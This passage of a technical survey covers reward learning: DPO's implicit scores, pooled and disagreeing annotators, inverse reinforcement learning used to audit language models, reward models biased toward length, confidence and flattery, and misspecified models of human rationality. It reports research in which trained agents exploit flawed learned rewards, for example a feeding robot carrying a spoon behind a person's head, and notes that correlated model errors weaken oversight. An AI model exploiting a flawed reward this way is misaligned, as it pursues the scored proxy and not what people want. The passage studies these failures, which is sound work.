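In the itinerary example, the first answer's probability rises from 20% to about 40%, so its implicit score is about 0.70. The second answer's probability falls from 80% to about 60%, so its score is about −0.30. The reward pairs (2, 1) and (7, 6) both reduce to these two scores. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every set of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as an implicit score, so the method can represent any preference that the Bradley-Terry model can.

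The implicit scores are less absolute than they look, because their level depends on the reference model. If the reference model had started at 80% for the first itinerary and 20% for the second, the same human choices would have led to scores of 0.14 and −0.86, still a gap of 1. An implicit score therefore cannot measure quality across prompts any more than an ordinary score can.

DPO also depends heavily on which answers the labellers saw. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a result by Song and colleagues that methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons need data covering everything the policy might write, while methods that generate fresh answers during training need data covering only what the best policy would write. If no good itinerary appears among the comparisons, training on a fixed dataset does not directly make the model more likely to write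 one. This requirement is similar to the one for linked comparisons, but it concerns whether training finds a good policy as well as whether the data determine its score.

### What pooling people hides

So far we have treated the labellers as one person. In practice, developers pool many people's answers and fit a single score to them, which hides information that no amount of pairwise data can recover.

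Suppose half of one group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both groups split evenly on every pair of answers, so they produce identical data, and a reward model gives all three answers the same score in both cases. But nobody in the first group ranks B last, and nobody in the second ranks A last. If people value their first choice at 10, their second at 8 and their last at 0, the answer that nobody in a group ranks last averages 8 and the other two average 5. A developer who wanted the answer with the highest average would need B for the first group and A for the second, but could not tell from the comparisons which group had made them.

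Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove more generally that binary comparisons cannot identify a hidden mixture of annotator types, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. In the example, a single full ranking is enough to tell the groups apart. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey related results and report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are also enough. Two are enough in the example because everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first group, but prefers C to B in the second. Detecting this difference requires a dataset that records which annotator made each comparison.

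The example assumes that people never err. With Bradley-Terry errors and values of 10, 8 and 0, the first group would choose A over B 44% of the time and the second group 56%, so errors would distinguish the groups, just as they reveal the size of gaps for a single person. But errors do not always distinguish populations. Suppose everyone in one population prefers a cheap top-floor flat in Lisbon to a hotel by 1 point. In another population, four people in five prefer the flat by about 2.4 points, and the fifth, who is travelling with a parent who cannot manage stairs, prefers the hotel by 20. Labellers from either population choose the flat 73% of the time, but the average preference is 1 point for the flat in the first population and about 2 points for the hotel in the second.

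Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist unless the chance of a choice rises linearly with the gap. Under Bradley-Terry, that chance levels off as the gap grows, so a person with a gap of 20 affects the pooled rate barely more than one with a gap of 5. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on the same problem, finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

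The pooled score still has a definite meaning. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, with unlimited comparisons and an unconstrained score for each answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here measures the share of comparisons an answer wins against alternatives drawn at random from the pool. This happens because, at the minimum of the training loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate. If people shared one reward and erred as Bradley-Terry assumes, this ranking would match the ranking by that reward.

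When people disagree, the learned ranking may not match what most of them want. If 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so B gets the top score although most people prefer A. Without C in the pool, A would have scored highest. The learned order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to sample. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the result. Defenders of this scoring method, known as the Borda count, would reply that B is a fair compromise because it is nobody's last choice. Using the method is still a choice about how to combine people's preferences, and a developer who thinks of disagreement as noise makes that choice without noticing.

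Pooling can also produce data that no single score fits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of comparisons favour A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. Each rate requires a score gap of log 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps add up to 2.08, but score gaps round a cycle must add up to zero. The paper also shows that giving the reward model a richer representation of the text can worsen this problem, because the model then separates answers that a cruder one would group together, which exposes more cycles. In experiments on synthetic and real preference data, a representation of intermediate size often fitted best. Unlike the example of the two groups, where information was missing from the data, these comparisons contain information that a single score cannot represent.

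### Finding out why people disagree

People can split evenly between two answers without holding opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that produce an even split. In the first, everybody answers at random. In the second, half the people always choose one answer and half always choose the other. In the third, nobody has a preference, and people toss a coin because the form requires a choice. The table applies the paper's formulas to the three cases.

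| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers | Choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Firmly split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Ordinary preference data contain only the first column, so they cannot distinguish the populations. Depending on the population, a developer should average out the noise, personalise the assistant, or have it ask. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, when each choice is scored as +1 or −1, the difference between the first two columns is exactly half the variance between people's average answers. Repeat questions therefore measure lasting disagreement, and an option to abstain measures indecision. In simulations with three such populations, a rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than guessing which of these responses was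 right, while a rule that also used repeats and abstentions reliably identified the right one.

These tests used data generated to match the theory, and the proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given what that person is like. Real labellers may remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency. Someone who first chose at random would then appear to have a firm preference, so the repeated questions would have to be well separated or reworded.

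*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the size of preferences. It proves that when comparisons are anonymous, no estimator that minimises a loss over the data, as most practical methods do, can consistently recover how much reward gaps vary between people. It proposes recording pairs of comparisons by the same person and training a model to predict the two choices jointly.

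*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses ordinary comparisons to train a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, meaning something that affected the choices but is missing from the data, such as who the labeller was. This can help when disagreement affects how often answers are chosen. Suppose half of labellers love an answer and half hate it, so that it wins about half its comparisons both with a mediocre answer that scores 0 and with a decent one that scores 2. No single score fits both results, since a score of 0 would fit the first but predict a win rate of only 12% against the decent answer. A distribution with one peak far above 2 and another far below 0 fits both well. But the method cannot distinguish the two groups that rank A, B and C, because both produce the same data.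 It seems most useful for detecting where a single score leaves something out, which richer data would be needed to explain.

Another way to get richer data is to record how people choose between answers. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates the strength of a preference from signals such as response time, assuming that a quick choice reflects a strong preference. It compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's choices, because some people are slower than others. On simulated data, it matched Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. Strength still depends only on differences between answers, so even a perfect measure of it would not reveal the prompt-dependent shift f(x).

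### Running IRL on language models

An auditor who wants to know what a finished model was trained to pursue faces the same ambiguity. If training reached the best policy under the penalty, the formula behind DPO lets the auditor recover the training reward, apart from its scale and the shift f(x), by computing log(π/π_ref) from the probabilities of the trained model and its reference model. Real training doesn't quite reach that policy, and an outsider may not have access to either model's probabilities. Two recent studies infer the reward from sampled text instead.

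In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they could check their results against it. They then paired non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the original model and fitted a score that ranks the non-toxic output above the toxic one by a margin. To fit the score, they trained only a single linear layer on top of the original model's frozen internal representation of the text. The loss gave extra weight to mistakes that favoured toxic text.

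On test sentences, the recovered score separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, where guessing would give 50%. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered scores to retrain the original models. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.38% to 6.15%, slightly below the 6.71% reached by training with the classifier. The larger model's fell from 23.65% to 22.29%, against 22.16% with the classifier. The larger model's result is weak evidence either way, because the original training had reduced its toxic output so little that there was hardly anything to recover.

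The method returned many rewards that fit about equally well. Over 60 rounds of training, it produced 60 versions of the reward for the smaller model. Eight had an F1 above 0.80 (F1 combines the share of toxic texts a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right), but the sizes of the rewards they assigned differed widely. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety a strength, and suggest that each version reflects a different human preference and that a practitioner can choose one to suit the task or average several.

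That interpretation is hard to accept for this experiment, because the true reward was a single classifier and the variety cannot have come from differences between people. The variety shows how little the data constrain the score. Having several possible rewards may help someone designing a new one, but an auditor wants to know which one the model was trained on. The accuracy figures also need to be read with care, because the training examples were already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. The experiment shows that a known goal can be recovered from labelled examples of it, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

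In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) measured the ambiguity. They used six models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters, again trained against a toxicity classifier. For each prompt, they sampled one completion of about 20 tokens from the trained model and one from its original version, and treated the trained model's completion as the preferred one. They assumed that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of text features. As in Bayesian IRL, they estimated a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single set of weights.

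The data arrived in five equal batches, and the distribution after each batch was the starting point for the next. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distribution narrowed every time. Bou and colleagues then trained the original model afresh, using the distribution's average as the reward. With the reward from the first batch, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", and it stopped responding to the prompt. With the rewards from later batches, its text was fluent and its toxicity fell about as far as it did under the true classifier. The failure after one batch is probably the most useful finding for an auditor, because it shows that a reward can rank completions well and still be a poor target for training.

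However, a narrowing distribution does not prove that the ambiguity is disappearing. Bou and colleagues track the log determinant of the covariance matrix, which in their model is the sum of the weights' log variances. That sum falls if some variances shrink, even if partial identifiability leaves others unchanged. Their other check is more reassuring, because it found that uncertainty rises as text gets further from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989.

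Both studies score a completion without looking at the prompt, which assumes there is no prompt-dependent shift f(x). The reward is then undetermined by at most one constant shared by all texts, so a single threshold for toxicity makes sense. Bou and colleagues choose theirs using a separate validation set, but they found the recovered reward better calibrated for comparing two completions than for judging one alone. They attribute the remaining uncertainty about single texts to ambiguity in the texts. Learning from comparisons may also contribute, because two completions of the same prompt tend to share a topic, and any feature they share cancels out when they are compared.

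Ignoring the prompt is reasonable for toxicity, since an insult is usually an insult whatever came before it. It would not work for helpfulness, because a detailed list of Lisbon hotels is a good answer to only a few requests. An auditor looking for helpfulness would have to let the reward depend on the prompt, and the unknown shift would return.

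## Ambiguity from limited data

No amount of data would remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping or the prompt-dependent shift. More often, though, developers have data that fit two goals equally well when other data would distinguish them. Suppose the laptop sits at the left edge of the table in every demonstration with the mug. "Keep away from the laptop" and "keep away from the left" then fit equally well, and a single demonstration with the laptop on the right could decide between them.

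Partial identifiability and limited data have different remedies, though people often merge the two problems because both leave several rewards that fit. Partial identifiability calls for another kind of evidence or another environment. When the data are merely limited, more evidence of the same kind can be enough, but it has to be varied, so a thousand more demonstrations with the laptop on the left would not help.

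When several rewards fit the data, the learner must still return one, and its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others, determines which. Ng and Russell stated theirs as an explicit rule. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, starting weights and training details, and nobody chose it to suit the particular preference being learned.

### Accurate reward models, bad behaviour

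Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that is only correlated with what matters. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied it in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

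Each task had a known true reward. Tien and colleagues used it to label pairs of trajectories and to judge the results, but hid it from the learner. They made the trajectories by adding varying amounts of random movement to an expert policy. A small neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons, and an agent then trained on that reward for a million steps.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
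|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The fault was in the learned reward, not in the agents' training. In all three tasks, the agents successfully maximised a reward that gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one (277 against 124 in Feeding).

In Feeding, most trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The right penalty is the spoon's distance from the mouth in centimetres, but the network learned something closer to a signed distance, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The two are identical as long as the spoon stays in front. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the right penalty is 10 and the learned one is −10, which is a bonus, so the robot carried the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

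In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the learned reward gave it a small weight. Even that small weight was worth exploiting because the agent could move its joints far faster than anything in those data.

The test comparisons could not reveal any of this because they came from the same noisy expert and contained no rapid spinning. The dataset is also less impressive than its size suggests, since 324 trajectories can form 52,326 pairs.

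Tien and colleagues then removed joint angles and velocities from the network's inputs. This greatly improved performance on Reacher, where neither affects the true reward. Removing the same kind of input did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position, which the true reward does depend on. Noisy labels led to much worse policies even though test accuracy stayed high, and some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

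Missing information hurt performance even more. When the reward model's inputs excluded the food, success in Feeding fell from 97% to 4% because the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. An agent trained on the true reward with the same restricted inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so those inputs were enough to perform the task but not to learn its reward.

These experiments are a harsh test in one respect, because Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before any agent trained on the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues had already found that this works badly on Pong. Anyone who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would mark it down at once, but they have to be shown it first. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting comparisons in rounds, though they explored this only briefly.

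*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for causal confusion in a learned reward. A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when the reward used in training is correct. When the coin in the game CoinRun always lies to the right, agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin. If an assistant recommends expensive hotels, either failure could be the cause. The reward model may have scored expense highly, or it may have scored every training example correctly and the assistant still learned to favour expensive hotels.

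### Indifference and inattention

Data can also be limited because the person teaching the robot has too much to attend to. Someone guiding an arm by hand has to keep the mug level and steer round a bystander, which may leave little attention for the laptop. If the mug passes 10 centimetres from the laptop in one demonstration and 50 in the next, the person could be indifferent to the laptop, or could care a good deal about it but have been busy.

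Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express this by changing the Boltzmann-rational model. They replace its single β with one for each feature, which stands for the attention that the feature received. The probability of a demonstration is then proportional to

exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + βₖwₖfₖ)

where w is a feature's importance, as before. Attention and importance enter only as a product. An importance of 10 with an attention of 0.1 predicts exactly the same demonstrations as an importance of 1 with full attention, and if attention is zero, the importance could be anything.

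This ambiguity goes away once the person gives a few demonstrations with the laptop in mind. Even unlimited demonstrations would not remove it if the person stayed equally distracted, so the system needs to work out which feature to mention.

Merker and colleagues' method starts from the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. Features that a person controls stay within a narrow range, while neglected ones vary more. But the variance of a feature measured in centimetres cannot be compared directly with that of one measured in degrees, and some features hardly vary whatever the person does. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators for every possible subset of features a person might attend to, draw many samples of ten demonstrations, and record the variances. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those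 who did not.

The system then treats each subset of features as a hypothesis about what the person neglected. For each subset, it multiplies together the subset's prior probability and the probabilities of the observed variances under the matching reference distributions, then picks the subset with the highest product. The number of subsets grows from 16 with four features to 256 with eight, so a language model first discards features that a typical person would not care about in this task, such as the distance to a fork.

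Variance alone can't separate indifference from inattention, because both make demonstrations vary. The language model filters out many cases of indifference in advance, and the robot asks the person for more demonstrations to try to settle the rest. It tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, so that they can demonstrate with that in mind. If the distances now cluster, the person evidently cared about them. The learner fits one set of weights to both batches. For the features it asked about, it assumes the person paid little attention in the first batch and close attention in the second. It assumes the reverse for all other features.

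In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup for a person who cared about the laptop, a bystander, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. When one feature was neglected, whichever it was, the method recovered a better reward than requests about random features did, and it came close to a version given the right feature. With two neglected features, the size of the advantage depended on the pair. Neglecting table height did little harm to begin with, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. The simulated people followed the attention model exactly, so these results show that the method works if the model is right.

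A study with twelve participants and a real robot arm is more informative about people. Each participant corrected the robot without guidance, after watching it attempt the task, and after it named the feature it was uncertain about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the request but not the robot's ability to detect which feature was uncertain. On a scale where 1 is the full range of reward among the test trajectories, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when participants had watched the robot's attempt.

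These differences are statistically clear but small, and they depend on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues removed the attention weights and treated all demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the feature was named. When they applied the weights in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the participants' workload, and they liked it no better than watching the robot, with five votes for each and two for no guidance.

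The request changed what people did. Most reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged what it had failed to learn. Still, most of the measured gain seems to come from the robot knowing what each demonstration was about. A robot that has just asked about the laptop can reasonably assume that the person was thinking about the laptop, and can interpret the answer accordingly. But it may mistake a participant who ignores the request for one who considered the laptop and didn't mind. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

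### Length and style in reward models

People who compare written answers have limited attention too. They can see length, layout and a confident tone at a glance, but checking whether a hotel in Lisbon has a lift takes several minutes. If labellers skip that check, their comparisons look much like those of people who care about layout and not about lifts. Even careful labellers may produce misleading data, because good answers are often longer than bad ones, so length correlates with quality much as speed correlated with reward in Reacher.

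In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, against 171 for the originals. Padding should not affect how often a model scores the correct answer above the wrong one. The oldest model performed at chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded.

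Several newer models instead penalised length, so a concise wrong answer could beat a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length and apparently overcorrected.

Other biases were more uniform. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a model got right unaided, the models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

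In a newer test, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) ran five reward models on pairs of answers in which style favored one answer and people preferred the other. On average, the models chose the answer people preferred only 33% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pairs were selected from a large set of human votes to mislead the models, so the result shows that the models usually followed style in these conflicts, but not that reward models are worse than chance in general. Editing the last layer of each model to weaken its dependence on attributes such as length and confidence raised the average by 18 points, to about chance.

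Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while training without the penalty changed neither.

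Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation pressure had shifted from length to confidence. That is plausible, but a short answer also leaves less room for reasoning, so brevity itself may have caused part of the loss in accuracy.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a real fix from a substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward, because the outcome depends on what the language model writes after training, which the fixed set may not contain. Among 30 published works on reducing bias, they found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. They advise using the corrected reward model to train the language model or select answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results.

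### Errors that reward models share

A natural way to find where the data leave the goal open is to train several reward models and look for disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues did with an ensemble of three. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works for text in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The accuracy of the 25 varied by only about a percentage point on held-out data.

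The reward models agreed much less about new answers. Given 16 candidates, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers first more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. Some of the models' preferences therefore came from the pretraining seed rather than from human judgments.

Averaging several reward models helped select better summaries, as judged by a larger reward model. For the largest models, the selected summaries beat the original model's 90% of the time when the average covered five reward models from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when all five came from one run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Because a median or minimum across models isn't meaningful if each has its own prompt-dependent shift f(x), Eisenstein and colleagues first added a term to the loss that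 pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

But averaging cannot remove an error that every member makes. About 8% of the answers in the human data for the assistant task were lists, but after a model was trained against the ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Human labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and all the reward models had extended that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. Disagreement in an ensemble is good evidence that the data leave something undetermined, but agreement may only mean that the members share the same biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this. It gives a guarantee for ensembles of unbiased reward models, which does not cover ensembles whose members inherit the same mistakes from a common base model.

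In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabulary as an answer. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

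Ordinary preference data contain little about what the greatest thing ever is, so it makes sense that the answer comes from the base model. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the difference was moderate. Even so, a developer who chooses a base model for its benchmark scores also gets its leanings on anything the labellers never compared.

### Whether scale has helped

More comparisons reduce the base model's influence. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during training, and overcoming it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. A gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000. Another pair of reward models, built on Llama and Gemma by a different method, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that method is designed to preserve some of the base model's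 abilities and may also preserve its leanings.

The most favourable evidence comes from *WorldPM*, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as the preferences. Errors on answers with planted flaws, such as false statements or irrelevant content, fell steadily as data and model size grew. On questions with a definite right answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests. The models also became more neutral about style with scale.

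Tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because some of those tests reward style, which would lower a more neutral model's score even if its answers were just as good.

Larger reward models also seem less prone to flattery, at least within one family. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models built on Qwen with the same training pipeline. The 0.6-billion-parameter model sided with a user's wrong suggestion 43% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so 24% of the time. But another 8-billion-parameter model, from a different developer, did so 58% of the time, so training matters at least as much as size. In Liu and colleagues' test of conflicts between style and preference, two reward models from one series scored 36% with 3 billion parameters and 34% with 8 billion.

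Leanings inherited from pretraining may even grow in larger models. Christian and colleagues compared Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of up to 27 billion, and the difference over "Freedom" and "Love" almost always widened with size. They compared the language models themselves, so the result does not show that reward models built on them would differ more after training.

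Larger models also make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as capability rises, even after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are also more alike among more accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Both papers studied language models in general, but most reward models start as language models. If the pattern holds for reward models, larger ones will make fewer errors, but the remaining errors will be harder to find by comparing models.

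## Models of human rationality

Any method that learns a goal from people depends on an assumption about how their choices follow from what they want. Researchers call a wrong assumption of this kind misspecification. Unlike ambiguity, which leaves the learner with several rewards that fit the choices, misspecification can leave it with a single wrong reward that fits them well, and more data then makes the learner more confident in that reward.

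### The standard model of noisy choice

Most methods assume Boltzmann rationality. A person with a set of options chooses option c with probability

P(c) = exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

where R(c) is the reward of option c and the sum runs over all the options c′. As before, β sets how reliably the person picks the best option, and at 0 the person chooses at random. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

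Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula with an idea from bounded rationality. Suppose a person settles for choices whose reward falls short of the best option's by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have that shortfall, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the choices as evenly as the shortfall allows. The derivation maximises the entropy −Σ P log P while holding the average reward at ε below the best, and β is the multiplier on that constraint. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when one knows nothing else about a person's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the mistakes are random.

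Jeon and colleagues also use the formula to treat very different kinds of evidence in the same way. The designer lists the options the person had and supplies a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The robot then treats what the person did as a noisy choice from that list.

| What the person does | Assumed options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two paths | The two paths | The path itself |
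| Guides the arm by hand | Every path the arm could take | The path itself |
| Pushes the moving arm | Every push the person could give | The planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switches the arm off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
| Says "keep away from the laptop" | Everything the person could say | An even mix of all the paths that fit the words |

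This also lets a robot learn from its off switch. A person who stops the arm could have left it alone, so the robot can infer that its plan was probably worse than standing still, even though the person demonstrated no path and made no comparison. The last row is a crude model of instructions, and more detailed models of speakers improve on it.

The list of options can matter as much as β. Demonstrations don't come with a list of alternatives, so the designer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can make the inference wrong. If a chair blocks the way round the laptop, for example, the person has to guide the mug over it. If the robot's sensors miss the chair, its model still includes the detour, and it infers that the person hardly minds having the mug above the laptop. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied mistakes of this kind, and Skalse and Abate report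 that the results can be catastrophic. The comparisons that developers collect for reward models largely avoid the problem, since both options are on the screen. This advantage doesn't extend to the typed instructions that the finished assistant receives.

### What a wrong beta does

Suppose the arm can take route A, which is 1 metre long and passes the laptop, or route B, which is 2 metres long and avoids it. The reward is minus the length in metres, minus a penalty w for passing the laptop. Route A scores −1 − w and route B scores −2, so the gap in favour of A is 1 − w. A person chooses A seven times in ten. Under the Boltzmann formula, this means that

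β(1 − w) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

and the value of w depends entirely on the β that the learner assumes.

| Assumed β | Inferred w | Average shortfall ε, in metres of path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −3.24 | 1.27 |

With β = 0.2, the learner treats the person as so erratic that even a modest majority for A must reflect a huge preference, so it infers that the person likes having coffee carried past the laptop. Seven hundred choices of A in a thousand would lead to the same estimate with far more confidence. The last column restates each β as a claim about the person. Someone could plausibly give up an average of either 5 or 25 centimetres of path through careless choices, and the choices alone don't show which figure fits this person.

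A wrong β does more damage in this example than it does in general. Skalse and Abate prove that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, a wrong β only multiplies the whole reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. Here the penalty per metre was fixed at 1, so the whole error went into w. A learner that estimates both penalties can do better if its data also include choices between a 1-metre and a 2-metre path with no laptop nearby. A person whose true β is 1 picks the shorter of these 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 5 would then put the penalty per metre at 0.2 and w at 0.03. Both are too small by a factor of five, but their ratio is right. If the learner kept the penalty per metre fixed at 1, it would predict that the person picks the shorter path 99% of the time, and the mismatch with the observed 73% would show that β was wrong.

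A uniformly wrong β does little damage when training a language model. Dividing every score by five has the same effect on training as multiplying the penalty λ for drifting from the reference model by five, and developers tune λ anyway. A β that varies within the data causes more trouble. If labellers judge travel questions carefully and tax questions carelessly, fitting a single β underestimates the differences between tax answers.

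### People with consistent biases

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people with eight kinds of bias. It starts with the equation a perfectly rational planner uses to value a situation and alters one part at a time. Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, short-sighted planners look only a few steps ahead, and loss-averse planners care more about losses than gains. Simulation allowed the researchers to check each inferred reward against the true one, which nobody can do with a real person.

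When the learner knew the exact bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias could, at some strengths, make people easier to learn from than perfectly rational people. This happens because biased people sometimes behave differently under different rewards when rational people would not. In a driving task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four candidate rewards. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. The learner gave the true reward a probability of about 50% (a geometric average over the trials) after watching the short-sighted driver, compared with about 25%, no better than guessing among the four, after watching the far-sighted one.

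The learner did much worse when it treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more.

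A rough model of the bias was often enough to prevent this. The learner usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, even if its model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness. The finding that a wrong model does damage is probably more useful in practice than the finding that bias can help, because bias helps only when the model of it is precise. Each simulated person also had a single known bias, while real people have several at once.

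*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves which errors in three standard models of human behaviour still allow sound inferences about a person's reward, given unlimited data. The third, the maximum causal entropy model, is related to Ziebart and colleagues' model and assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumption about the person | When the learner still finds the best policies | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
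|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Only if the assumption is exactly right | Almost never, even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the person's most frequent actions are the best ones in every situation | If only β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If only the size of the bonus is wrong |

The condition for Boltzmann rationality in the middle column allows almost any pattern of mistakes, as long as the person chooses the best action more often than any other. Someone who usually heads for the smaller, nearer reward violates it, so the theorem is consistent with the simulations.

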